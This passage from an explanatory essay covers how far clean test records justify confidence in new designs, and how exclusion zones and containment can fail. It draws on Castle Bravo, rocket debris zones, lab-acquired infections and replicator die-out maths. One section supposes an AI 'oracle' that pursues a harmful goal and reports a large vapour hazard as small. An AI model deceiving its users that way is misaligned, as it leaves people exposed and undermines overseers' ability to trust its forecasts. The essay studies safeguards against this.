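The weakest step is the prior, which is how confident engineers were in the design before testing it. Engineers have been badly wrong about systems that they had developed and checked at great expense. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. With a design from a new AI system, engineers may have no history of comparable designs. If they can defend only 50% confidence that the mine trucks are sound, 1,000 clean trips justify 200 more, not 3,000.

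### When the next trial is not like the last

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, that the conditions and the design stay the same, and that the record is accurate. They fail if harm appears too late to be recorded, or if a designer has arranged for a fault to appear only after testing. They can also fail when harm appears promptly and nobody has hidden a fault, for example if conditions change.

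Suppose a delivery robot fails only in fog, and its makers run 100 trips a day for ten clear days. If they treat the 1,000 trips as independent, they get an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But trips on the same day share the same weather, so the makers have run only ten independent trials for this fault. They can't rule out that a quarter of all days would bring failures.

Bishop and colleagues think independence is an acceptable approximation when accidents are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that doubt about independence can eventually undermine confidence even if no test ever fails. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, obtained the same result for a car's safety monitor. As clean results accumulated, the worst-case confidence first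 rose and then fell towards zero. It can fall because a very long clean run has two possible explanations. Either the system is reliable, or easy conditions last a long time and all the tests have taken place in them. An assessor who can't exclude the second explanation has to give it more weight as the run gets longer.

When the conditions of use change, old evidence becomes weaker but still has some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a case where an assessor starts out 80% confident in a vehicle and 90% confident that its new surroundings are no harder than the old ones. After 200 clean scenarios in the new surroundings, the assessor can claim 84% confidence. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old surroundings raises this only to about 90%, and further old evidence adds little.

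Waymo's good record over hundreds of millions of miles, mostly on ordinary streets, did not show whether its cars could handle a closed freeway lane. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, describes what followed. Incidents in construction zones led to restrictions in May 2026, after which Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the service from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

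Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its record. Strictly speaking, each update starts a new record. Bishop and colleagues would let a company keep its old record if it can show convincingly that the update did not make the vehicle less safe. This is hard to show for machine-learning software, because trying to fix one behaviour can make others worse.

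The level of detail in the record also affects how much confidence it justifies, but only after the first failure. The safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied repeatedly decides whether a car can continue or must brake. It can intervene needlessly or miss a danger. A coarse record counts these failures together, while a detailed one separates them. In one of their illustrative cases, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor with a coarse record needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion.

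The gap arises because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two kinds of error. If the monitor has just made that kind, the assessor has strong grounds to doubt that it is good. An assessor who knows only that "one failure" occurred will miss this and regain confidence too soon. If, for all the assessor knows, a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error, no number of further successes is enough to restore the assessor's confidence.

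A conservative method alone therefore can't make up for missing detail, because it finds the worst case only for the evidence assessors give it. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest figure. Keeping the details is better still, and they may also favour the company. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined reports of 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Many of these crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

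## Exclusion zones and other caps that rest on predictions

A clean record can't rule out a rare disaster, so people who test something dangerous also try to limit the harm one could do. If the danger is an explosion or a poisonous cloud, they often clear everyone from an exclusion zone around the test. Whether the zone is a true cap on harm depends on how they chose its size.

Suppose the company with the new solvent process runs it in a one-litre flask. No more than a litre can escape, even if the chemists are wrong about the reaction. If the company instead runs the process at full size in a desert, it has to rely on a prediction. The chemists expect any vapour to travel two miles, so the company clears everyone within three. That limit holds only if the process behaves roughly as the chemists expect, and the company wanted a limit because it might not. If the chemists have misunderstood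 the reaction, the same mistake can cause the accident and make the zone too small for it.

Other precautions share this weakness. Laboratories, for example, choose a biosafety level for a microbe according to how dangerous they expect it to be.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Planners expected about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Wellerstein's *Castle Bravo at 60* (2014) gives the usual explanation, which is that the designers wrongly assumed only one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would react, but the other, lithium-7, reacted too. Wellerstein adds that the wind changed and carried radioactive fallout over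 inhabited atolls instead of open ocean.

Within about five hours, a white powder of pulverized coral coated with radioactive material was falling on Rongelap Atoll, more than 100 miles away. Children played in it. The people on Rongelap received an estimated 130 roentgens, while the task force running the test normally limited its own members to 3.9. Over the following weeks, many of the islanders developed skin burns and some lost hair. Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026) cites a US National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout may account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people who were on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae. Fallout also reached the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One died that September, though people still dispute whether the radiation or his medical treatment killed him.

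Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the number of overexposed islanders at 665. The same figure appears in the most detailed study of the accident, Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013). Judging by that study's separate counts, which add up to 665, the figure seems to include 82 people on Rongelap and Ailinginae, 154 on Utirik, 28 American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik and about 401 people on Ailuk. If so, most of the 665 lived on Ailuk. The task force never evacuated Ailuk's residents, although it expected their lifetime dose to be several times the limit for its own staff.

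Those it did evacuate waited between one and three days, partly because of the forecast. The servicemen left Rongerik on 2 March, the people of Rongelap and Ailinginae on 3 March and those of Utirik on 4 March. On the afternoon of the test, a radiation meter on Rongerik went off the top of its scale. The commanders doubted the reading because untrained men had reported it and a survey aircraft had found nothing when it was due to be near Rongerik. The same aircraft had found heavy contamination just where the forecast placed the cloud. Several days later the commanders learned that it had changed its route and never passed near Rongerik. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that by nine on the evening of the test the commanders knew enough to conclude that they would have to evacuate Rongerik and Rongelap. Even then, orders for urgent survey flights sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

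After Bravo, the authorities replaced the published Danger Area, a rectangle of about 150 by 300 nautical miles, with a sector that reached 450 nautical miles from a point between Bikini and Eniwetok, the other test atoll. The new zone was about eight times as large.

### The forecast behind the zone

Kunkle and Ristvet reject much of the usual account. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Ristvet at the defence agency that published their study, so they had some reason to defend the people who ran the test. But they cite the original messages and reports, so others can check their claims.

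Kunkle and Ristvet write that Castle Bravo's yield of 15 megatons was not a complete surprise. The designers sent the test's scientific leaders a radio message on 18 February 1954 that gave a maximum of about that size. They did not expect a yield that high but wanted safety planners to allow for it. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used a still higher figure when deciding how far away aircraft should stay. Wellerstein's *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013) gives 6 megatons as the maximum predicted yield. Kunkle and Ristvet have the better evidence, since they cite a dated message and Wellerstein gives no source for his figure.

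In their view, the decisive mistake was about the cloud. To forecast fallout, the planners had to estimate where the radioactive debris would be when it began to fall. They pictured a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere, about 60,000 feet up. They expected debris above that height to stay aloft until it was too dispersed and too weakly radioactive to hurt anyone. The real cloud spread out above that height to a width of about 100 miles, and it was full of coral grains heavy enough to fall within hours. Most of the fallout on the islands came from this upper cloud.

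The planners had drawn this picture largely from Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952. Afterwards, scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris, and many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the wind blew most of it north over open sea, where nobody was measuring. At a meeting in December 1953, scientists acknowledged that if Mike's debris had come down, no measurement would have detected it. But because Mike had seemed to go well, the planners had already relaxed their precautions for the next stage, the Castle tests. They had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike, but their policy for Castle was to avoid evacuating islanders if at all possible.

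The change of wind is also a doubtful explanation. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the important high-level winds differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini, also told Congress in 1994 that no unexpected shift was to blame. He argued that the commanders knew of the danger, because winds at 20,000 feet were heading towards Rongelap and the task force had moved its smaller ships further away. Kunkle and Ristvet call this "insulting nonsense" and say that the ships moved because light winds would keep fallout near Bikini, and that the forecast put Rongelap about 40 miles outside the hazard area.

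The record of the midnight briefing supports part of each account. The planners considered a wind towards Rongelap as the most pessimistic case and mentioned the atoll by name. They went ahead because they calculated that fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to get there, too long for a significant amount to arrive. This is good evidence that the exposure was not deliberate, but it also shows that the islanders' safety depended on an estimated travel time.

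Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the predicted yield would have contaminated the atolls, because even a much smaller explosion would have produced a huge upper cloud. They point to Union, a later test of about 7 megatons, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing, compared with 75 miles for Bravo's at the same age. They regard these clouds as broadly similar, but the difference could have mattered to Rongelap. At its full width of about 100 miles, Bravo's cloud extended roughly 42 miles further on each side than the column in the forecast, just enough to cover the 40-mile gap. If Union's cloud grew in the same proportion, it ended about 60 miles wide and extended only 22 miles further than the column, not enough to cover the gap. This comparison is crude, and Union lifted less coral because the task force fired it from a barge. Leaving the upper cloud out of the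 forecast was clearly a serious omission at either yield, but it is uncertain whether a smaller explosion would have harmed the same people.

### Lines on the map

The *Lucky Dragon* was about 25 miles outside the Danger Area when the bomb went off. Weisgall and the physicist Ralph Lapp, who wrote an early book about the boat, both treated this area as the region where planners expected dangerous fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that it was mainly meant to keep foreigners too far away to learn how powerful the bombs were.

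The U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Danger Area for Operation CASTLE* (1952), a memo written more than a year before the test, partly supports them. It describes the area as "not of great importance" for safety and of considerable value for security. But it also gives fallout as one of the reasons for creating the original zone around Eniwetok. Officials had moved the eastern edge of the enlarged area so that the people of Rongelap could keep fishing and gathering breadfruit at Ailinginae. A sailor could not have learned any of this from the chart, and might reasonably have assumed that the water outside the line was safe.

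For fallout, the planners used a separate wedge, 30 degrees wide and 500 miles long, pointed where they expected the wind to carry the cloud. *Protection of Transient Shipping During Operation CASTLE* (1954), a memo written nine days after Bravo, explains that they chose this length because they assumed a cloud would travel about 500 nautical miles in 24 hours and be harmless after that. The wedge proved long enough, since even Utirik was only about 315 miles away, but it was too narrow because it started from a source only 15 miles wide.

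The Navy had also been diverting ships, mainly American ones, from a broader sector much like the Danger Area that the authorities adopted after Bravo. The larger official zone therefore did more to alert foreign crews to the danger than to change where the planners saw it.

### Errors about the design and errors about how harm travels

Bravo's designers underestimated the bomb's yield, and its forecasters were wrong about how the fallout would travel. The error in yield was fairly easy to allow for, because the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy. An explosion 2.5 times as powerful as expected therefore needs a blast zone only about 36% wider. Ogle could allow for this by keeping aircraft further away, and Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

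The planners also added margins to the fallout forecast. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, and counted particles as small as 70 micrometres instead of stopping at 100, which doubled the hazard area because smaller particles drift further. They also widened the area by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10. These precautions would have been sensible if the forecast had been roughly right, but it left out the upper cloud, and none of the margins accounted for that.

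An exclusion zone can therefore fail even if the designer understands the design perfectly. A chemist may know exactly how much vapour a burst tank would release but not know that cold air collecting in a nearby valley would carry the vapour into a village. People can often study how harm travels without running the dangerous design, for instance by releasing a harmless tracer gas and measuring where it goes.

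### Rocket launches

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires rocket launch companies to keep aircraft out of any place where the chance of dangerous debris hitting one would exceed 1 in a million. This chance is the probability that the rocket fails, multiplied by the probability that its debris would then hit an aircraft there. If engineers estimate that a rocket has a 1% chance of failing, the company must keep aircraft out of any place where debris from a failure would have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one. If they raise their estimate to 10%, that threshold falls to 1 in 100,000 and the exclusion zone grows, even though the debris would fall in the same way.

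SpaceX's Starship rocket broke up over the Atlantic on 16 January 2025 and again on 6 March. Debris from the January flight came down around the Turks and Caicos Islands. Both times, air traffic controllers delayed or diverted flights. Before the next launch, in May, the FAA enlarged the aircraft hazard area from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles in length and told SpaceX to avoid the busiest hours. It cited the earlier failures and SpaceX's plan to reuse a booster for the first time. Like the authorities after Bravo, the FAA enlarged the zone only after harm had occurred where forecasters had thought it unlikely.

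The FAA can extend the exclusion zone during an accident, a protection that worked badly at Bikini. If debris may fall outside the closed area, controllers can clear more airspace while the debris is still coming down. This works because they usually know within minutes that a rocket has failed and can speak to every airliner nearby. People on Rongelap had no radiation meter and no instructions for fallout, and the nearest meter could register only a fraction of the real dose rate.

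Rockets also carry equipment that destroys them if they leave a planned corridor. If it works, this equipment is a better cap than one based on a forecast, because it limits how far a rocket can stray even when nobody has predicted the cause. On Starship's first full flight, in April 2023, the vehicle held together for about 40 seconds after the destruct system fired.

### Limits that do not depend on the designer

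The most dependable limits come from quantities that anyone can measure. A tank that holds ten tonnes can't spill more than that. Engineers can also calculate the most energy its contents could release if they all reacted as violently as chemistry allows. This calculation doesn't require knowing which reactions will happen, so overlooking one can't make the answer too low. Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction when they treated part of the fuel as inert.

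Such upper bounds may be far above what anyone expects. Before the Mike test, scientists predicted about 10 megatons but thought 50 was a remote possibility. This much caution is practical for blast, because planning for five times the energy widens the zone by only about 71%. Harm from poisons is harder to bound, because some substances are millions of times more toxic than others. If a flask holds ten grams of a new compound, we know how much can escape but not how many people it could kill. If something can copy itself, the starting amount hardly limits the harm.

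A second team may notice what the first one missed, if it doesn't rely on the same data. Before Bravo, a second opinion was of little use because everyone was extrapolating from the same few explosions. A naval laboratory made its own estimate by scaling up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton test in Nevada, and it also placed the inhabited atolls far from danger. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, had given a valuable warning that a 10-megaton explosion at ground level could leave lethal radiation 30 to 50 miles downwind, but Rongelap was more than twice as far away. He later wrote that simple scaling from Nevada would have stopped the test. Kunkle and Ristvet answer that the naval laboratory had tried such scaling and found nothing alarming.

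Disagreement between teams can still show how uncertain a prediction is. Three groups mapped Bravo's fallout afterwards, and all three maps fitted the readings from the islands reasonably well. Yet one group attributed about 90% of the fallout to the head of the cloud, while another put 80% of the radioactivity in the stem. If planners had seen disagreement this wide before the test, they would have known that nobody could yet predict where the fallout would land, and they could have cleared every place that any of the maps showed as dangerous.

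Forecasters can also base a margin on their own past errors. Suppose a team has made 19 forecasts of how far harm would travel, and in the worst of them the true distance was three times the forecast. If the next test is comparable with the others, each of the 20 forecasts is equally likely to have the largest error, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that harm will travel more than three times as far as the next forecast. After *n* forecasts, the chance that the next error will be the largest yet is 1/(*n* + 1). Mike was the only close precedent for Bravo, so even if the planners had measured Mike's fallout perfectly, there would have been a 1 in 2 chance that their error for Bravo would be larger. A new kind of design may resemble none of the earlier ones, and then the calculation doesn't apply.

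### When an AI supplies both the design and the forecast

Suppose an oracle designs the solvent process and also predicts how far the vapour could travel. If the design rests on an error about the reaction, the forecast will probably contain the same error. If the oracle is pursuing a harmful goal, it can report a large hazard as a small one, and the company will leave people within reach of the vapour. Göpfert and colleagues advise against letting the system that generates a design also validate it. Their advice therefore applies to the exclusion zone too. Asking a second AI may help less than expected, because developers often train different systems on much the same data.

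The company can still rely on its own staff to weigh the ingredients, calculate the maximum energy and forecast the vapour's path with their own weather models. The staff also need to buy and analyse the ingredients themselves, since an upper bound on the energy in a tank is useless if they are wrong about what the tank contains. The oracle can contribute a proof that the process cannot release more than a certain amount of energy, if people or a simple program can check every step. Nobody then has to trust the oracle's judgement, but someone must still check that the real tank matches the one in the proof.

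The oracle's forecast is useful as a warning. The company could adopt a rule that the forecast may enlarge the zone but never shrink it, so that a false forecast would at most take up extra land and cause delay. It could also assume that an alarming instrument reading is correct until someone has checked it on the spot, even if the forecast puts the vapour elsewhere. The commanders at Bikini did roughly the opposite when they discounted the reading from the meter on Rongerik.

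If the oracle's product is a new compound of unknown toxicity, measuring the quantity is not enough to set the size of the exclusion zone. Before any tests, the only worst case the company could defend is that the compound is about as poisonous as the deadliest known substance. A zone based on that assumption might be too large for any available site. The company would then have to make much less of the compound or keep it behind barriers that work however poisonous it turns out to be.

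## Containment and how often it fails

Unlike an exclusion zone, a barrier can work even if people have misjudged the hazard behind it, but they must build it strong enough and maintain it. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have tried to build and maintain such barriers for decades, and their accidents give some idea of how often containment fails.

### Biosafety levels

Microbiologists work at one of four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one below.

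| Level | Barriers | Air | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary room with a door and a sink | No special ventilation | Lab coats, handwashing, no eating |
| 2 | Cabinets for work that could spray droplets | Cabinets filter their own air | Restricted entry, training for the particular microbe |
| 3 | Rooms separate from other laboratories, with two sets of doors | Air flows inwards, and filters clean it on the way out | All open work inside cabinets |
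| 4 | A sealed zone, with airtight suits or fully enclosed cabinets | A dedicated supply, with filters in both directions | A shower on leaving, sterilization of all waste |

Officials also sort known microbes into four risk groups. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) explains that group 1 microbes do not make healthy adults ill, while those in group 4 are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, endanger the wider community and usually have no treatment. The risk group doesn't determine the biosafety level, because one organism can belong at different levels depending on what people do with it, how much they have and how concentrated it is, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

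These judgements draw on experience of how ill a microbe has made people, how it spread and which treatments worked. Nobody has that experience with an organism that an AI has just designed. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* describes level 1 as suitable for well-characterized agents that are not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults. A new design is not well characterized, and it is "not known" to cause disease only because nobody has come into contact with it.

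A laboratory can choose a containment level for a new design by reasoning from its nearest natural relative, as King and colleagues could with their virus, but the inference gets weaker as designs move away from nature. A more cautious laboratory would start at a high level and step down as results came in, much as the US National Institutes of Health did with recombinant DNA, though it might struggle to find the space. At the end of 2024, only eight of the 230 American institutions registered to hold the most dangerous microbes and toxins could work at biosafety level 4, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates them.

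The program's accident figures suggest that containment depends heavily on knowing what is being handled. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, in which a microbe or toxin exposed a worker or got past the first barrier. Registered laboratories sent 83 of the reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as diagnostic ones, which may handle a patient's sample on an open bench before finding a dangerous microbe in it. Releases at unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who then received medical monitoring or treatment. An AI-made organism poses a similar problem, because its makers have to choose their precautions before they know what it does.

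Labels can also be wrong. In 2003 a student in Singapore caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in a laboratory where the SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus. In 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accidentally mixed a harmless flu strain with the dangerous H5N1 strain, and nobody noticed until the culture they sent had reached another laboratory.

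### Infections among laboratory workers

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and online reports for accidents. They found that 309 people had caught infections from 51 pathogens in laboratories, and eight had died. The 309 are people, although Garbuglia and colleagues describe them as incidents. A single outbreak among American students and laboratory employees accounts for 109 of them.

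The review attributes 69.3% of the infections to procedural error, a broad category that includes poor training and unsuitable protective equipment and covers both suspected and confirmed breaches. One bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, caused half of all the infections, and the review attributes 150 of those 154 cases to procedural error. Excluding all the *Salmonella* Typhimurium cases, the share due to procedural error falls to about 41%.

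Bang, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development*, counted 338 laboratory infections in reports from 2011 to 2020. *Salmonella* again made up about half, with 164 cases. They listed the route of exposure as unknown in 81.1% of all cases, so it must have been unknown for at least 100 of the *Salmonella* infections. The two reviews probably cover many of the same people. If so, the reviewers differed mainly in how much they inferred from reports that give few details, and the 69.3% figure is much less reliable than it looks.

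Human error is nonetheless common. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments with fluorescent tracers in which people made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps. Even at the lowest rate, someone who pipettes 200 times a day would make about one error a week, though most would do no harm. Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine accidents that led to infections, and most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years.

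### Escapes through people and through the building

Blacksell and colleagues list 16 escapes separately from the infections. They attribute ten to procedural error and one to engineering, and give no cause for the other five. In four of the 16, the pathogen never got beyond the laboratory's outer barrier.

In three of the escapes, laboratory workers caught SARS, in Singapore in August 2003, in Taiwan that December and in Beijing in the spring of 2004. Garbuglia and colleagues count six cases: one from a level 3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan and four from one level 3 laboratory in Beijing. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, put the Beijing laboratory at level 2. The virus spread to other people only in Beijing. Sources differ on whether it reached 6 or 11 of them, and one researcher's mother died.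 Blacksell and colleagues list 905 people as exposed across the three escapes.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drainage pipes at Pirbright, in southern England, and contaminated nearby farms. No worker caught it. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in the wild, but vaccine makers still used it, so a laboratory source was very likely.

In 2019 a factory in Lanzhou, China, was making a vaccine against *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long-lasting fever. The factory used expired disinfectant, and the bacteria escaped and drifted through the air to people nearby. By the end of November 2020, the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases, about 34 times the number of laboratory infections that Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide over two decades.

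An infected worker can start an outbreak only if the disease passes from person to person. *Brucella* very rarely spreads this way, but it infected thousands of people around the factory because the air carried it to them. An infected worker is also easier to trace, since doctors can ask about the person's job and contacts, while people who live near a vaccine factory have little reason to connect a fever with it. Regular health checks on staff might have caught the SARS infections sooner, but they would not have helped at Pirbright, where a livestock virus escaped through the drains.

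Anthrax escaped in a similar way from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Workers removed a clogged exhaust filter, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without one. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives the official figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no president admitted the accident until 13 years later.

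### Counts without denominators

These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows exactly how many laboratories there are. Sixteen escapes would be a far worse record for 20 laboratories than for 20,000. Garbuglia and colleagues quote totals of 43, 69 and 110 for level 4 laboratories worldwide, although the 69 includes some still under construction. One survey found 3,515 laboratories at level 3.

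Comparisons between levels have the same problem. Microbes in risk group 2 caused 81% of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, and those in group 4 caused 1%. But far more people handle the milder microbes, so these shares don't show that level 2 laboratories are more dangerous to work in.

Many accidents also go unreported because workers fear blame and laboratories fear losing funding, according to Manheim and Lewis. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* adds that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Manheim and Lewis collected 71 events from 1975 to 2016, including some deliberate attacks, by following leads in books, news stories, official documents and earlier lists. They did not search systematically, and they regard their total as a lower bound. An earlier review that relied on a database of medical papers found only three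 of the 71.

Canadian figures give a rough idea of how much such searches miss. Blacksell and colleagues found three laboratory infections in Canada in almost 22 years. El Jaouhari and colleagues, who work for the country's public health agency, found nine accidents that led to infections in six years, about 11 times the yearly rate. Countries that look harder find more infections, which may be why 238 of the 309 in the worldwide review were American. Researchers can also find more by searching harder. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 cases, more than twice as many as the earlier review, though it covered only about three more years.

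Missing reports make accidents look rarer than they are, but they also make the typical accident look worse. Of the 70 leaks since 1901 that Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues collected, 80% led to cases in the community, whereas none of the 273 releases reported in the United States in 2024 made anybody ill. People often discover a leak only because someone falls ill, so the historical list overrepresents serious leaks. The American figures include minor events because the law requires laboratories to report them.

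### The arithmetic of many laboratories

Even a low failure rate adds up when many laboratories do the same kind of work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape each year. A single laboratory then has about a 2% chance of an escape in ten years. Fifty laboratories working for ten years make 500 laboratory-years, and the probability that all of them pass without an escape is

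0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of at least one escape is therefore about 63%.

The chance of an escape depends heavily on the yearly rate per laboratory, which nobody knows. If about 3,600 high-containment laboratories had operated throughout the period that Blacksell and colleagues studied, 16 escapes would imply a yearly rate of roughly 0.02% per laboratory. At that rate, the chance of an escape from the 50 laboratories falls to about 10%. If only one escape in ten becomes public, the yearly rate returns to 0.2% and the chance of an escape to 63%. These estimates are very crude, because many of the laboratories opened during the period and some of the escapes came from vaccine factories.

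The calculation also treats all 50 laboratories as equally careful. If five of them instead carried all the risk, at 2% a year each, the chance of at least one escape would be almost the same, about 64%, but closing those five would remove it. Inspectors who can identify the worst laboratories can therefore greatly reduce the risk without making the others any safer.

A company might speed up its tests of AI-made organisms by using 50 laboratories instead of one. The chance of an escape in a given year would then rise almost fiftyfold, even if each laboratory were as careful as the first.

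### Stopping an outbreak after an escape

If an escaped organism can copy itself, the harm depends largely on whether people can stop it spreading. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) simulated a population with realistic households, schools, workplaces and commutes, in which one worker at a laboratory in the Netherlands catches a new flu strain. They counted an outbreak as contained if it ended within five months with fewer than 1,000 cases.

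The results depended mainly on R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. When the authorities did nothing, about 75% of escapes died out by chance at an R₀ of 1.1, but fewer than 20% did when R₀ was above 2.

In the main scenario, the authorities began to respond three days after the first warning. They closed the laboratory, quarantined its workers' households, traced the contacts of each case and shut 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. These measures contained more than 90% of escapes as long as R₀ was no higher than 1.5. Estimates for the 2009 flu pandemic range from 1.2 to 1.6, so such a strain would probably be containable. Containing a strain like that of the 1918 pandemic, which had an R₀ of 1.8 or more, would require finding most of the infected close contacts and acting within three to five days.

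Some simulated outbreaks began without anyone connecting them to the laboratory, because the first worker's infection went unnoticed and the virus passed to strangers. For the more transmissible strains, this could happen in 5% of escapes if the authorities detected 60% of infected close contacts, and in 15% if they detected 40%. These outbreaks eventually infected about half the population. With an R₀ below 1.5, an escape in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to start an outbreak than one in London.

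The model leaves out vaccines and antiviral drugs, which might make containment more likely. But it assumes that health services watch the area around a laboratory unusually closely, which may be too hopeful. SARS was easier to stop than flu would be, because people without symptoms hardly ever pass it on, while up to half of flu infections may come from people who don't feel ill. The successful response to the SARS escapes therefore offers only limited reassurance about flu.

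We can estimate the chance of a large outbreak by multiplying the chance of an escape by the chance that people fail to contain it. With a 0.2% yearly chance of an escape at each of the 50 laboratories, the chance of a large outbreak within ten years is about 10% if one escape in ten gets out of control, and about 55% if eight in ten do.

### The case for containment and the dispute over risk

Most breaches go no further than the laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program states that work in the laboratories it regulates has killed no workers and caused no reported illness among the public since the program began in 2003. Merler and colleagues cite 639 American release reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved an infection, and none of the people infected died or infected anyone else. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that many experts consider the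 risk of an escape low where rules are well developed and strongly enforced.

These records are evidence that layers of protection work. When a glove tears or a tube spills, another barrier usually remains, and doctors can often give antibiotics before an exposed worker falls ill. Without containment, the same accidents would presumably have infected many more people.

However, the program's claim covers only the work it regulates. Manheim and Lewis mention Malcolm Casadaban, a Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted because it seemed safe. A company could easily make the same misjudgement about a design that an AI describes as harmless.

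Merler and colleagues, however, consider the growing number of laboratories a serious threat to human health. They cite an estimate that each laboratory has a 0.3% chance of a release per year, which would give 50 laboratories a 78% chance of at least one release in ten years.

People can reach such different conclusions from much the same figures because they count different things. In 2010 about 10,600 Americans had approved access to the regulated microbes and toxins. If that number was typical of the seven years and all 11 infections were among people with approved access, roughly one worker in 6,800 caught an infection each year. A laboratory with 20 workers would then have about a 0.3% chance of an infection each year. People who regard each infected worker as the possible start of a pandemic will find this rate alarming, while those who count only infections that spread to others will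 find none.

Eleven infections without onward spread are too few to settle the matter because, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, they can't rule out a 24% chance that the next one will spread. Many of the regulated microbes, such as anthrax and *Brucella*, also seldom pass between people. Infections with them reveal very little about how a contagious flu strain would behave, so the evidence is thinnest for the microbes that could start a pandemic from one infected worker.

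## Designs that copy themselves

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a contagious microbe, a gene drive or a computer worm. Ten released copies may become ten million within a few weeks, so keeping a test small doesn't cap the harm.

### How often a small release dies out

Suppose each copy of a replicator leaves *R* further copies on average, in surroundings with room for many more. (For an infection, *R* is the R₀ of the flu simulations.) By chance, some copies leave none and others leave several. A common assumption is that the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, in which a copy leaves exactly *k* further copies with probability e⁻ᴿ*R*ᵏ/*k*!.

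Let *q* be the probability that one copy's line eventually dies out. If the copy leaves *k* further copies, all *k* of their lines have to die out as well, which happens with probability *q*ᵏ. Averaging over every possible *k* gives

*q* = exp(*R*(*q* − 1))

If *R* is 1 or less, the only solution is *q* = 1, so every line eventually dies out. If *R* is above 1, a second, smaller solution gives the true probability that a line dies out. When people release *n* copies, the chance that at least one line establishes itself is 1 − *q*ⁿ.

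| *R* | Chance of establishment from 1 copy | From 10 copies | From 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1.5 | 58% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These figures are close to those of the much more detailed flu model by Merler and colleagues, in which about 75% of escapes died out at an R₀ of 1.1, compared with 82% here.

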